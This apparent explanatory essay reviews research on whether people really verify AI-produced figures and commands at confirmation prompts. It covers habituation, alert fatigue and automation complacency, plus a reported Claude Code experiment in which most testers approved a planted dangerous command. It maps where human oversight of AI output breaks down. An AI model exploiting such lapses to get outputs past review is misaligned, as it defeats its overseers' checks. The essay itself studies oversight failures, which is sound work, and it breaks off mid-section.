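# Do People Check AI-Produced Figures When They Are Short of Time?

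## What it means to perform a confirmation check

A confirmation check interrupts the user and asks them to approve an output before anyone submits it or acts on it. Many products that produce figures with AI rely on a person to catch mistakes at this step. A dialog appears, and the person confirms or rejects a number before it goes into a report, a database or a payment. This protects against errors only if people check the number, including when they are busy. No known experiment varies time pressure and records whether people compare an AI-produced figure with its source before confirming it. The available evidence is indirect and comes from related areas, such as annotation, drug alerts and the supervision of automated machinery.

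Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave online workers a simple version of the task. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a value the researchers had prepared and attributed to an AI. One screen read, "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The figure is in tonnes, and Scope 3 emissions are indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as those from business travel. Workers chose "Correct" or "Incorrect", and some of those who chose "Incorrect" also had to type in the right value.

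Answering that question properly takes five steps:

1. Notice the prompt and read which value it concerns.
2. Find the source, here the cell for Scope 3 in 2020.
3. Compare the value in the cell with the value in the prompt.
4. Decide whether the value is right, which may also mean applying a rule (the figure has to cover the whole company, for instance, and be an amount in tonnes and not a percentage).
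5. Act, by confirming, rejecting or correcting.

A click on "Correct" records only the fifth step, so the log entry is the same whether someone worked through all the steps or clicked the button as soon as they saw it.

Some dialogs make the comparison impossible, even for an employee who reads every word, because they don't show the figures. According to the trade publication CMSWire, the screen behind a Citibank payment error of about $900 million showed a generic message that money would leave the bank and the question "Do you want to continue?", but no amounts.

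### What a completed check can still miss

Hospitals have long dealt with checks that are recorded but not really performed. Many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that observational studies put compliance between roughly half of doses and almost all of them, but many studies count a check as done once somebody has documented it, whether or not the second nurse looked independently. A check can also be incomplete. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation exercise in which participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. They checked the dosage, the item closest to an AI-produced figure, most often, but only 48% checked it.

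People can also check the right item and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses' exchange covered the faulty step, but neither nurse recognised the error. The study involved people checking other people's work, with no AI.

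A control-room experiment found the same failure with an automated aid. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system while an aid diagnosed its faults. Students had to click on individual readings to verify a diagnosis, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had not finished verifying, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down over the conflicting readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. Manzey and colleagues describe this as "looking-but-not-seeing", although they thought the data too thin to settle the matter and ran a second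 experiment. Verifying a diagnosis in a simulator differs from checking a number in a table, but in both cases a person can open the right information without noticing that it contradicts what they were told.

### Completion, approval and detection

Three separate measures describe a confirmation check: completion, approval rate and detection rate. Completion means that the user does the checking the step asks for, such as comparing the figure with its source, rather than just clicking. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that users accept, whether the item was right or wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong items that users reject or correct. Any software log is enough to calculate the approval rate. Measuring completion requires some record of what the user looked at. Measuring detection requires someone who already knows which items are wrong, so experimenters plant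 errors.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. Suppose that 3 items in every 100 are wrong. A perfect checker accepts the 97 correct items, for an approval rate of 97%. A user who accepts everything unread has a rate of 100%, only three percentage points higher. A user who rejects 3 items in every 100 at random also has a rate of 97%, but finds on average only 3% of the errors.

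In general, if *e* is the share of items that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *o* the share of right items that the user wrongly rejects, then

approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *o*) + *e*(1 − *d*).

When errors are rare, *e* is small and the detection rate hardly moves the total. This matters when interpreting approval rates for coding agents (AI programs that write and run code, and stop to ask permission for some actions) and override rates in medicine, where an override means dismissing an alert and carrying on with the original action. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, report that doctors override up to 90% of drug-allergy alerts, but the reasons doctors commonly give include that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. A high override rate could therefore come from careless doctors or from careful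 ones who receive mostly useless alerts.

The share of errors a user catches depends on how often they complete the check and how many errors they find when they do. Suppose an AI system extracts 1,000 figures, of which 20 are wrong, and the user completes the check for half of the figures and finds 80% of the errors in that half. The user would then check 10 of the wrong figures, catch 8 of them, and accept the other 12 wrong figures. The detection rate over all wrong figures is 40%, even though the user is quite good at finding errors when they check. The table shows how this rate changes with the two quantities, assuming the user never rejects a correct figure and accepts every figure they don't check.

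| Share of checks done | Errors found when the check is done | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Half | 80% | 8 | 12 | 99.2% |
| Half | 100% | 10 | 10 | 99.0% |
| All | 80% | 16 | 4 | 98.4% |
| All | 100% | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

In this example, getting the user to do every check helps more than making each check perfect, but it also takes more work. The user in the second row makes 500 comparisons to catch 8 errors, about one per 63, and doing all the checks would double the labour.

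The arithmetic also assumes that users are equally likely to check right and wrong figures. A user who is good at spotting suspicious figures might include all 20 wrong ones in the same 500 checks and catch 16. Someone who skips the long, awkward tables, which may be the ones the AI misreads, could catch almost none. The safety of the process therefore depends on which checks people skip as well as how many they complete.

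### Terms for the ways a check goes wrong

Beck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake a checker can make. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong AI output as right, and they measure it as the share of wrong values accepted. In the invented example it is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which equals 100% minus the detection rate. Overcorrection is rejecting a right output as wrong, measured as the share of right values rejected. When errors are rare, even a low rate of overcorrection can lead a user to reject more right figures than wrong ones. Of the 500 figures checked in the example, 490 are right, so a user who wrongly rejected 2% of those would throw out about 10 right figures while catching 8 wrong ones.

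Other terms describe why people stop checking. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt after seeing it many times. Alarm fatigue is a declining response to alerts among people who receive many, most of them uninformative. For on-screen messages, it is usually called alert fatigue. The two overlap, and the definition that Légat and colleagues adopt, a declining response after repeated exposure, would fit either. They differ in that a doctor with alert fatigue may ignore an alert after learning from the last fifty that they are usually pointless, whereas habituation alone would weaken the response even if every alert had been worth reading.

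Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds the condition that the lapse in monitoring must lead to a performance failure, so skipping an unnecessary check is not complacency under that definition. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automation failed to flag it, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice. Confirming a wrong AI figure is a commission error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more loosely for over-reliance on a system, even when other information contradicts it.

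In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to separate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. It describes complacency as occurring when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. This makes time pressure relevant, meaning a deadline, time limit or workload that makes every second spent checking a second lost to other work.

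### What is different about figures

A wrong number can look as plausible as the right one. A reader would not find 553 tonnes odd if the table had 533. FSCL, a New Zealand complaints body, describes a one-digit error in *One digit wrong, $100,000 gone*. In September 2025 a customer tried to transfer $100,000 to his account at a money transfer service, but got a digit wrong at the end of the account number. He had typed the number himself and mistook the final digits for the kind of suffix New Zealand banks use, so rereading it probably would not have helped him.

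A reader can look at the source and still miss some errors. Beck and colleagues planted four kinds in their emissions values: the wrong year, the wrong scope, a digit error, and a breach of the rules for what counts. A value from the wrong year does appear in the table, one column over, so a reader who only looks for the number will find it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes software for checking values extracted from business documents, similarly separates values that appear nowhere in an invoice from values that appear in the wrong role. The first kind is the strongest sign of fabrication, but no one can detect it from the answer alone. Catching the second kind requires checking the value's label, such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:". Unlike prose, some figures can also be checked against each other. Line items should add up to the subtotal, and an invoice date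 should come before the due date. These checks don't require returning to the source, but they don't work on a single emissions figure.

For most figures, the check means going back to the document, and much of the work is finding the right passage. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes pipelines at the drug companies Bayer and Roche that extract data from old study reports and return each value with its page number, section and verbatim source text. This reduced the searching reviewers had to do, though they still had to compare each value with its source and judge whether it was right. It also let them see whether the model had used the wrong section or misread the right one.

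Software can also do part of the comparison. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), which used an AI model to draft records about research papers, raises a concern about "a fluent but unsupported value". A check of 372 entries from 31 of the records found 19 errors (5.1%), all in a single non-numeric field. For numbers, a mechanical check confirmed that 231 figures on scale and 155 on diversity appeared in the papers concerned. That is useful to confirm, but it would not by itself expose a genuine number copied from the wrong column.

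### Three accounts of the skipped check

Researchers disagree about why people skip confirmation checks, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. One explanation is habituation. After enough identical prompts, people click by reflex, and the remedy is to show fewer prompts or vary how they look. Another is complacency towards automation that is usually right. In that case, redesigning the dialog would do little for users whose attention is elsewhere, and it would be better to let them see the system fail occasionally or to relieve them of competing tasks. The third is that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, so skipping a check may be quite sensible when errors are rare or harmless. The remedy is then to make checking quicker, or to ask for it only where a mistake would be serious. The same workplace can provide evidence for more than one explanation.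 Among the nurses in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, some double-checked automatically and grew less vigilant, while others, short of time, deliberately skipped double-checking when they judged the risk to be low.

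## The view that repeated prompts become a reflex

Habituation can explain why people skip checks even if they are not lazy and have not decided that checking is a waste of time. Suppose an accounts clerk has confirmed 200 invoice totals that an AI system extracted, all of them correct. The prompt looked the same each time, and clicking "Correct" never caused a problem. By the 201st prompt, she recognises the dialog and clicks before reading it, so she will confirm the total even if it is wrong. On this view, every unnecessary prompt makes people less likely to read the next one, so a company that adds confirmation checks as a precaution may weaken the ones it already has.

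Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain the process with a theory from 1970. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When another warning appears, they automatically and unconsciously compare it with that model. If the warning and the model are similar, they respond less and rely on memory instead of looking properly. Each further match makes the model more stable, so they look less and less.

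Attention partly recovers after a break, because the memory of the warning fades. It also recovers when the warning looks different, because the new one doesn't match the remembered one. This response to a changed warning distinguishes habituation from tiredness, since a tired person should miss an unfamiliar warning too. It is harder to tell habituation from a learned expectation that prompts are pointless. The clerk's 200 correct totals could produce either, and so could the alerts in most workplaces, so workplace records are difficult to interpret.

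### Alerts in hospitals and clinics

Prescribing software records how doctors respond to each alert, sometimes over many years. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two large academic medical centres where overrides of drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so acceptance fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Another study in their review found a steeper rise in overrides, from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, but it covered only 105 alerts in 2001 and 420 in 2006.

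A growing habit of dismissing alerts would produce this pattern, but so would a rise in the share of alerts that are pointless. Légat and colleagues describe software that warns about whole classes of related drugs, many of them unlikely to cause a reaction, and allergy lists that hospitals struggle to keep accurate. Staff also come and go over nine years, so the figures don't show how the same people's responses change as they see more alerts.

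Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested several possible causes against each other. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary-care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Most of the useful evidence comes from the reminders, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts and that rate could hardly fall further.

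The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians ignored alerts because they had too much work, because the work was complex, because many alerts told them nothing new, or because each alert lost its effect over time. There were more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the researchers treated an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year.

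| Possible cause | Measure | Relation to accepting reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Patients and visits per year | None found |
| Number of reminders | Reminders per visit | 30% less likely to accept for each additional reminder |
| Uninformative reminders | Share that were repeats for the same patient | 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points |
| Complexity of patients | Average number of other conditions | Less likely, but not statistically significant after adjustment (p = 0.06) |
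| Desensitisation over time | Monthly acceptance of six new reminders | No consistent decline |

The data therefore supported the number of reminders and their repetition as causes, but not the amount of work or a gradual loss of effect. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. Those with an above-median share of repeated reminders accepted 17.0%, compared with 25.4% for the rest.

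Repetition may have trained these clinicians to dismiss reminders, but some of them may just have been consistent. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder had an 87.9% chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who already knows that a patient had the vaccine elsewhere has a good reason to dismiss the reminder again. Low acceptance could also cause more repeats, if ignored reminders come up again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple explanation of overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they take, explains this.

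Ancker and colleagues' evidence against desensitisation is fairly weak. Only six new reminders, shown to 46 clinicians, had enough data for the test. One showed an early peak followed by a fall, but it was a flu-vaccination reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine already. These clinicians were also used to thousands of reminders a year, so a new one in the same format may have seemed familiar from the start. Monthly averages would miss any fall that happened over the first few viewings. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

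Evidence on the effect of the number of alerts is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a randomised trial of public-health messages in which each additional message per week reduced the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect because it was randomised, but it measured whether people remembered messages, not whether they acted on alerts.

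The lack of a workload effect doesn't settle whether time pressure matters. Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits over a whole year and had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A clinician with relatively few patients could still be running an hour late on a particular afternoon.

Clinicians report clicking through alerts when they are busy. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen received the alerts in their own work: nine residents (doctors still in training), five advanced practice clinicians and one senior doctor. They said they were more likely to click through an alert during a high-priority task, such as writing admission orders. One said that someone entering orders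 quickly might click through one "because you're not paying as much attention".

The clinicians' main complaint, however, was false positives. These had made them distrust the alerts, and they now overrode most of them, appropriate or not. One clinician described patients whose records list opioids as an allergy because the drugs once made them itch. Each new opioid order for these patients triggers an allergy alert, and the clinician has to explain again that the allergy isn't real. The hospital was slow to remove unhelpful alerts. Its information systems team generally reviewed those with acceptance rates of 1% or less, and retired at most two a month out of thousands.

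These interviews show how clinicians understand their own behaviour, but not how common it is. Khan and Schnipper first emailed about 444 clinicians and got four positive replies. The other 11 joined after colleagues suggested they might be interested, so people with strong opinions about alerts may be overrepresented. The clinicians also attribute their behaviour to both repetition and a reasonable loss of trust, and interviews alone can't separate their effects.

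### Experiments with security warnings

Researchers who study computer security warnings can control what people see, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later viewings. The monthly averages that Ancker and colleagues used would not show a drop that fast.

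Vance and colleagues extended this work over five days. They scanned 15 people once a day and tracked their eye movements as they looked at 260 images for three seconds each. The images included 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed between viewings, for example through a red background or a jiggling animation. The researchers also showed new images of ordinary software each day, which helped them separate habituation from general fatigue.

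The average number of points where people's eyes stopped fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. These results match the theory well, but it also led the researchers to expect better overnight recovery for changing warnings, which they didn't find. The average time spent looking fell only from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds, so participants were still looking at the screen for most of the three seconds. They only rated how serious each warning was, and had nothing to accept or reject.

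In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues measured what people did. They built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. They told the students that the store was independent of the research team and that some apps might be dangerous. Before each download, a dialog listed the permissions the app requested. Students were told to reject any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

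The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission warnings, or fewer than five each per weekday. Of these warnings, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. Students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end of the three weeks. Vance and colleagues had randomly assigned 55 students to warnings that always looked the same and 47 to warnings that changed. Rejection fell to 55% among students whose warnings stayed the same and to 76% among those whose warnings changed.

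Their statistical model shows how small effects add up. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of rejecting a risky app divided by the chance of accepting it. Leaving aside the effect of breaks, the estimate for unchanging warnings is

log-odds of rejection = 2.08 − 0.027*n*,

where *n* is the number of warnings the student has seen so far. A single warning hardly matters, but the average student saw 71 of them, which takes the estimated chance of rejection from 89% to 54%. For changing warnings the formula is 2.32 − 0.012*n*, and the chance falls from 91% to 81%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app.

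This task is much like confirming an AI-produced figure. Students saw a familiar dialog in which only a short piece of text changed, and they had to compare that text with something else before accepting. The study also measured the detection rate, not just the approval rate. Students acted on fewer and fewer warnings, which is striking because more than a third of them contained a forbidden permission and students had no reason to think the warnings were usually empty.

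The students may have learned that ignoring a warning was harmless, since the researchers had checked that all the apps were safe. That could explain some of the overall decline. Boredom with the study is another possible explanation, because Vance and colleagues did not randomise the number of warnings each person saw. Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between the two groups, because a new colour or animation doesn't make a bad app more harmful or the text quicker to read. The 21-point gap is therefore good evidence that people give less attention to a prompt they recognise, although changing its appearance only slowed the decline.

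*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied how often online workers saw a dialog, comparing four levels of exposure. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, more frequent exposure cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in the message to a third. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which the text changed after a rapid series of dialogs and only 14% of people noticed immediately.

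Vance and colleagues object that participants in laboratory studies see far more warnings in one session than they normally would. The criticism is fair for security warnings, because most people see them only occasionally. It applies less to AI-produced figures, because someone who confirms several hundred extracted values in an afternoon could easily see prompts as often as participants in a laboratory study.

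Much of the older research is less useful because the researchers inferred habituation without measuring it, as in seven of the eleven earlier studies that Vance and colleagues list. In one of these, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. In another, people responded poorly to every version of a browser warning, and the researchers attributed this to habituation. People might also ignore a warning because they don't understand it or don't believe it, so researchers can't identify the cause from poor compliance alone.

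### Habits carried over from other dialogs

People may click through a dialog out of habit even when they have never seen it before. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested this idea by showing each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent request, which varied in features such as politeness and button wording. Polite requests and buttons that emphasised a free choice made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish careful decisions from automatic ones, and concluded that years of licence agreements had probably trained people to accept.

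If Böhme and Köpsell are right, users may click through a new AI product's first "Is this correct?" dialog as automatically as they clicked thousands of earlier "OK" buttons. But Böhme and Köpsell varied the dialog and not people's history with similar dialogs, so the role of past exposure is their interpretation. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), which reports field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, has the same gap. The researchers varied the cookie notice's position, the number of choices and the emphasis on particular options, but not how many notices people had already seen.

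### Permission prompts in a coding agent

The largest experiment on approving an AI system's output comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, and concerns commands rather than figures. In manual mode, Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts and described a growing "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

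Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. Careful users would therefore have a high approval rate too. The rise from 93% doesn't show that users became less attentive either, because the commands, the users or Anthropic's counting method may have changed between the two posts. Users reject the agent's proposed plans much more often than its commands, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

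Many users have switched off at least some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned on a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

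People switch off prompts deliberately, so these figures don't directly measure a reflex. Users may have noticed that they no longer read the prompts, or decided that the prompts weren't worth the interruption. Either way, they can no longer catch a dangerous command at that step.

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's choice.

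Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated classifier, which has since replaced the prompts as the default for many users, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

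We would expect this result from habituation, and the planted commands make it much better evidence than an approval rate. But Anthropic sells the product that replaces the prompts, so it benefits from a result that makes human review look poor. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If the position wasn't randomised, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as in carefulness. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue could also have lowered their performance.

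The experiment didn't vary time pressure either, and its 13.6% detection rate can't serve as an estimate of how often people catch wrong figures, because spotting a dangerous command is a different task. A programmer can recognise some destructive commands from the prompt alone, whereas checking a figure usually means opening the source. But comparing two numbers takes less expertise than working out what a command will do.

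Even taken at face value, the decline during a session explains only a small part of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. The difference is 36 of the 910 that got through. Supporters of the habituation view can reply that testers formed the habit within the first few prompts, or arrived with it after years of clicking through other dialogs. Anthropic doesn't define "early" or describe the testers' previous experience with coding agents, so its results can't confirm this. It also didn't record what testers looked at, so some may have read the command carefully and failed to see that it was dangerous.

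## The view that reliable automation makes people check less

Another explanation for skipped checks is that people become complacent because the system is usually right. On this view, the accounts clerk who has confirmed 200 correct invoice totals stops reading because she has never known a total to be wrong, whereas habituation would mean she stops because she has seen the same dialog 200 times. If complacency is the cause, changing the dialog's appearance each time wouldn't have kept her checking. She would start again if she noticed the system make a mistake, even if the dialog still looked the same.

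Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe two feedback loops behind complacency. Each time an automated aid gives good advice, people trust it a little more and put less effort into verifying it. This saves effort and seems to do no harm, so they check even less the next time. A failure lowers trust and gets people checking again, but only if they notice it. Someone who has stopped checking and turned to other work may never notice.

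Errors can easily go unnoticed when the clerk checks only some of the invoice totals. Suppose the system gets 1% of totals wrong. A batch of 200 then has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. If the clerk checks 50 of those totals at random and has an 80% chance of catching each error among them, she still has a 67% chance of seeing no errors at all. If she then assumes the whole batch is correct, she will overestimate the system's reliability and may check fewer totals next time. She could avoid this mistake by remembering that she checked only a quarter of the batch.

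If this explanation is right, people should check less as accuracy rises, even when they see few prompts. Someone who receives ten figures a day from a very accurate system should check fewer of them than someone who receives ten a day from an inaccurate one. If habituation were the only cause, both people would check about as often. In ordinary work, people see more prompts as the system's good record gets longer, so a clean test would keep the number of prompts the same and vary the accuracy.

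### Control rooms and cockpits

The idea comes from industries where machines took over work people had done by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators "will not monitor the automatics effectively" once the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She cited research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can reduce the need to watch the display, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken.

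One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them log readings. Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A dialog that made users retype an AI-produced total could fail for the same reason.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument rather than an experiment, and only its point about attention is relevant to checking figures. Bainbridge also thought that people couldn't check a computer's decisions in real time when it worked faster and took more factors into account than they could, but most people can compare a total with an invoice.

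In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

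This suggests that constant reliability makes people monitor less well mainly when they have other things to do, as most people who check figures at work do. The result doesn't fully test the prediction about accuracy, because constant reliability isn't the same as high reliability. It also covers only whether people detected failures, so it doesn't show whether they looked at the system less often or looked and missed the problem.

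The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either, and the bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. If a good record causes complacency, it makes sense that practice with a system that works well doesn't help, because it gives people more reason to trust the system.

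### How much of the evidence people open

A missed failure doesn't show how much someone checked, so Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They used a version of the life-support simulator from the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students click on readings to verify an aid's diagnosis. The aid also raised an alarm when it detected a fault.

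For each fault, the researchers determined in advance which readings a complete check required. A student's score was the share of these readings they opened. A student who opened three of five would score 0.6, and one who accepted the diagnosis without opening any would score zero. For an AI-produced figure, a similar measure would record whether the user opened the right page of the source document.

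The analysis covered 23 engineering students who had spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. The researchers then told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. Every diagnosis the aid gave in training was right, but for about half the students it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. It handled all ten correctly for the rest.

In the 100-minute test that followed, students opened an average of only 60% of the readings they needed over the first nine faults. Having seen the aid miss faults in training made no difference to this score, but students with that experience watched the system more closely when there was no alarm, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18% of the students with this experience failed to catch the fault in time, compared with 80% of those without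 it. By the second missed fault, the gap had almost disappeared (18% and 22%), probably because everyone had now seen the aid miss one.

The last fault came with a false diagnosis, and 74% of students acted on it. They were split almost equally between the two groups, and four-fifths of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Over the first nine faults, these students had opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89%.

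Missed alarms had made students watch for more missed alarms but not check diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse result. The aid gave some students false diagnoses during training, and they later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures were possible. However, they didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault. People seem to judge each function of a system by its own record. If this is also true of AI tools that extract figures, a user who catches a wrong date on an invoice may still not check the total.

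These results fit the complacency explanation, but they don't show that reliability caused the incomplete checking. The aid's diagnoses were equally accurate for both groups, so the results don't show whether students would have checked a less reliable aid more thoroughly. If each correct diagnosis made students a little less careful, checking should also have declined over the first nine faults, but it didn't. Their trust may already have been high after training, since they hadn't yet seen a wrong diagnosis.

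### The effect of one noticed failure

Reichenbach and her co-authors varied the aid's record more directly. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups, which differed in what happened before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The researchers had told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

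| Diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong one |
|---|---|
| 5 correct | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| 20 correct | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| 1 wrong, then 5 correct | 0 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 20 correct | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

Of the students who had seen an early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the two longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%. The more thorough students didn't take significantly longer, but opening a reading in this simulator took only a click, and finding the right passage in a long report would take more time.

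After the failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they had lost, but they were still checking almost everything at that point. Habituation alone wouldn't explain the increase in checking, because the failure didn't give students a new kind of prompt. The difference also persisted for two hours, which weakens the possible reply that any surprise briefly restores attention.

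Reichenbach and colleagues showed that a failure increases checking, but there is much less support for the claim that a good record gradually reduces it. Among students who hadn't seen a failure, trust rose as the aid kept working, but the amount they checked didn't fall significantly over the two hours. Fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, although the difference could easily be due to chance. With 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and 20 correct diagnoses is a short record compared with the thousands of figures an AI system might extract.

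Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 hadn't opened everything they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them couldn't report the readings correctly when the researchers asked what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings. This is better evidence for "looking-but-not-seeing" than click records alone, because it includes what students remembered. A product that logs whether users open the source document would therefore overestimate how many complete the check.

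Reichenbach and colleagues report that the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% in their group's earlier experiments, so none of these percentages reliably predicts how often office workers would accept a wrong figure.

### Evidence from current AI tools

The evidence on current AI is less direct. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave 77 people a chat assistant based on GPT-4 and planted plausible errors in its answers. Participants ranked survival equipment by importance, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers set time limits and made the tasks hard enough that people would need the assistant's help to finish. Software recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

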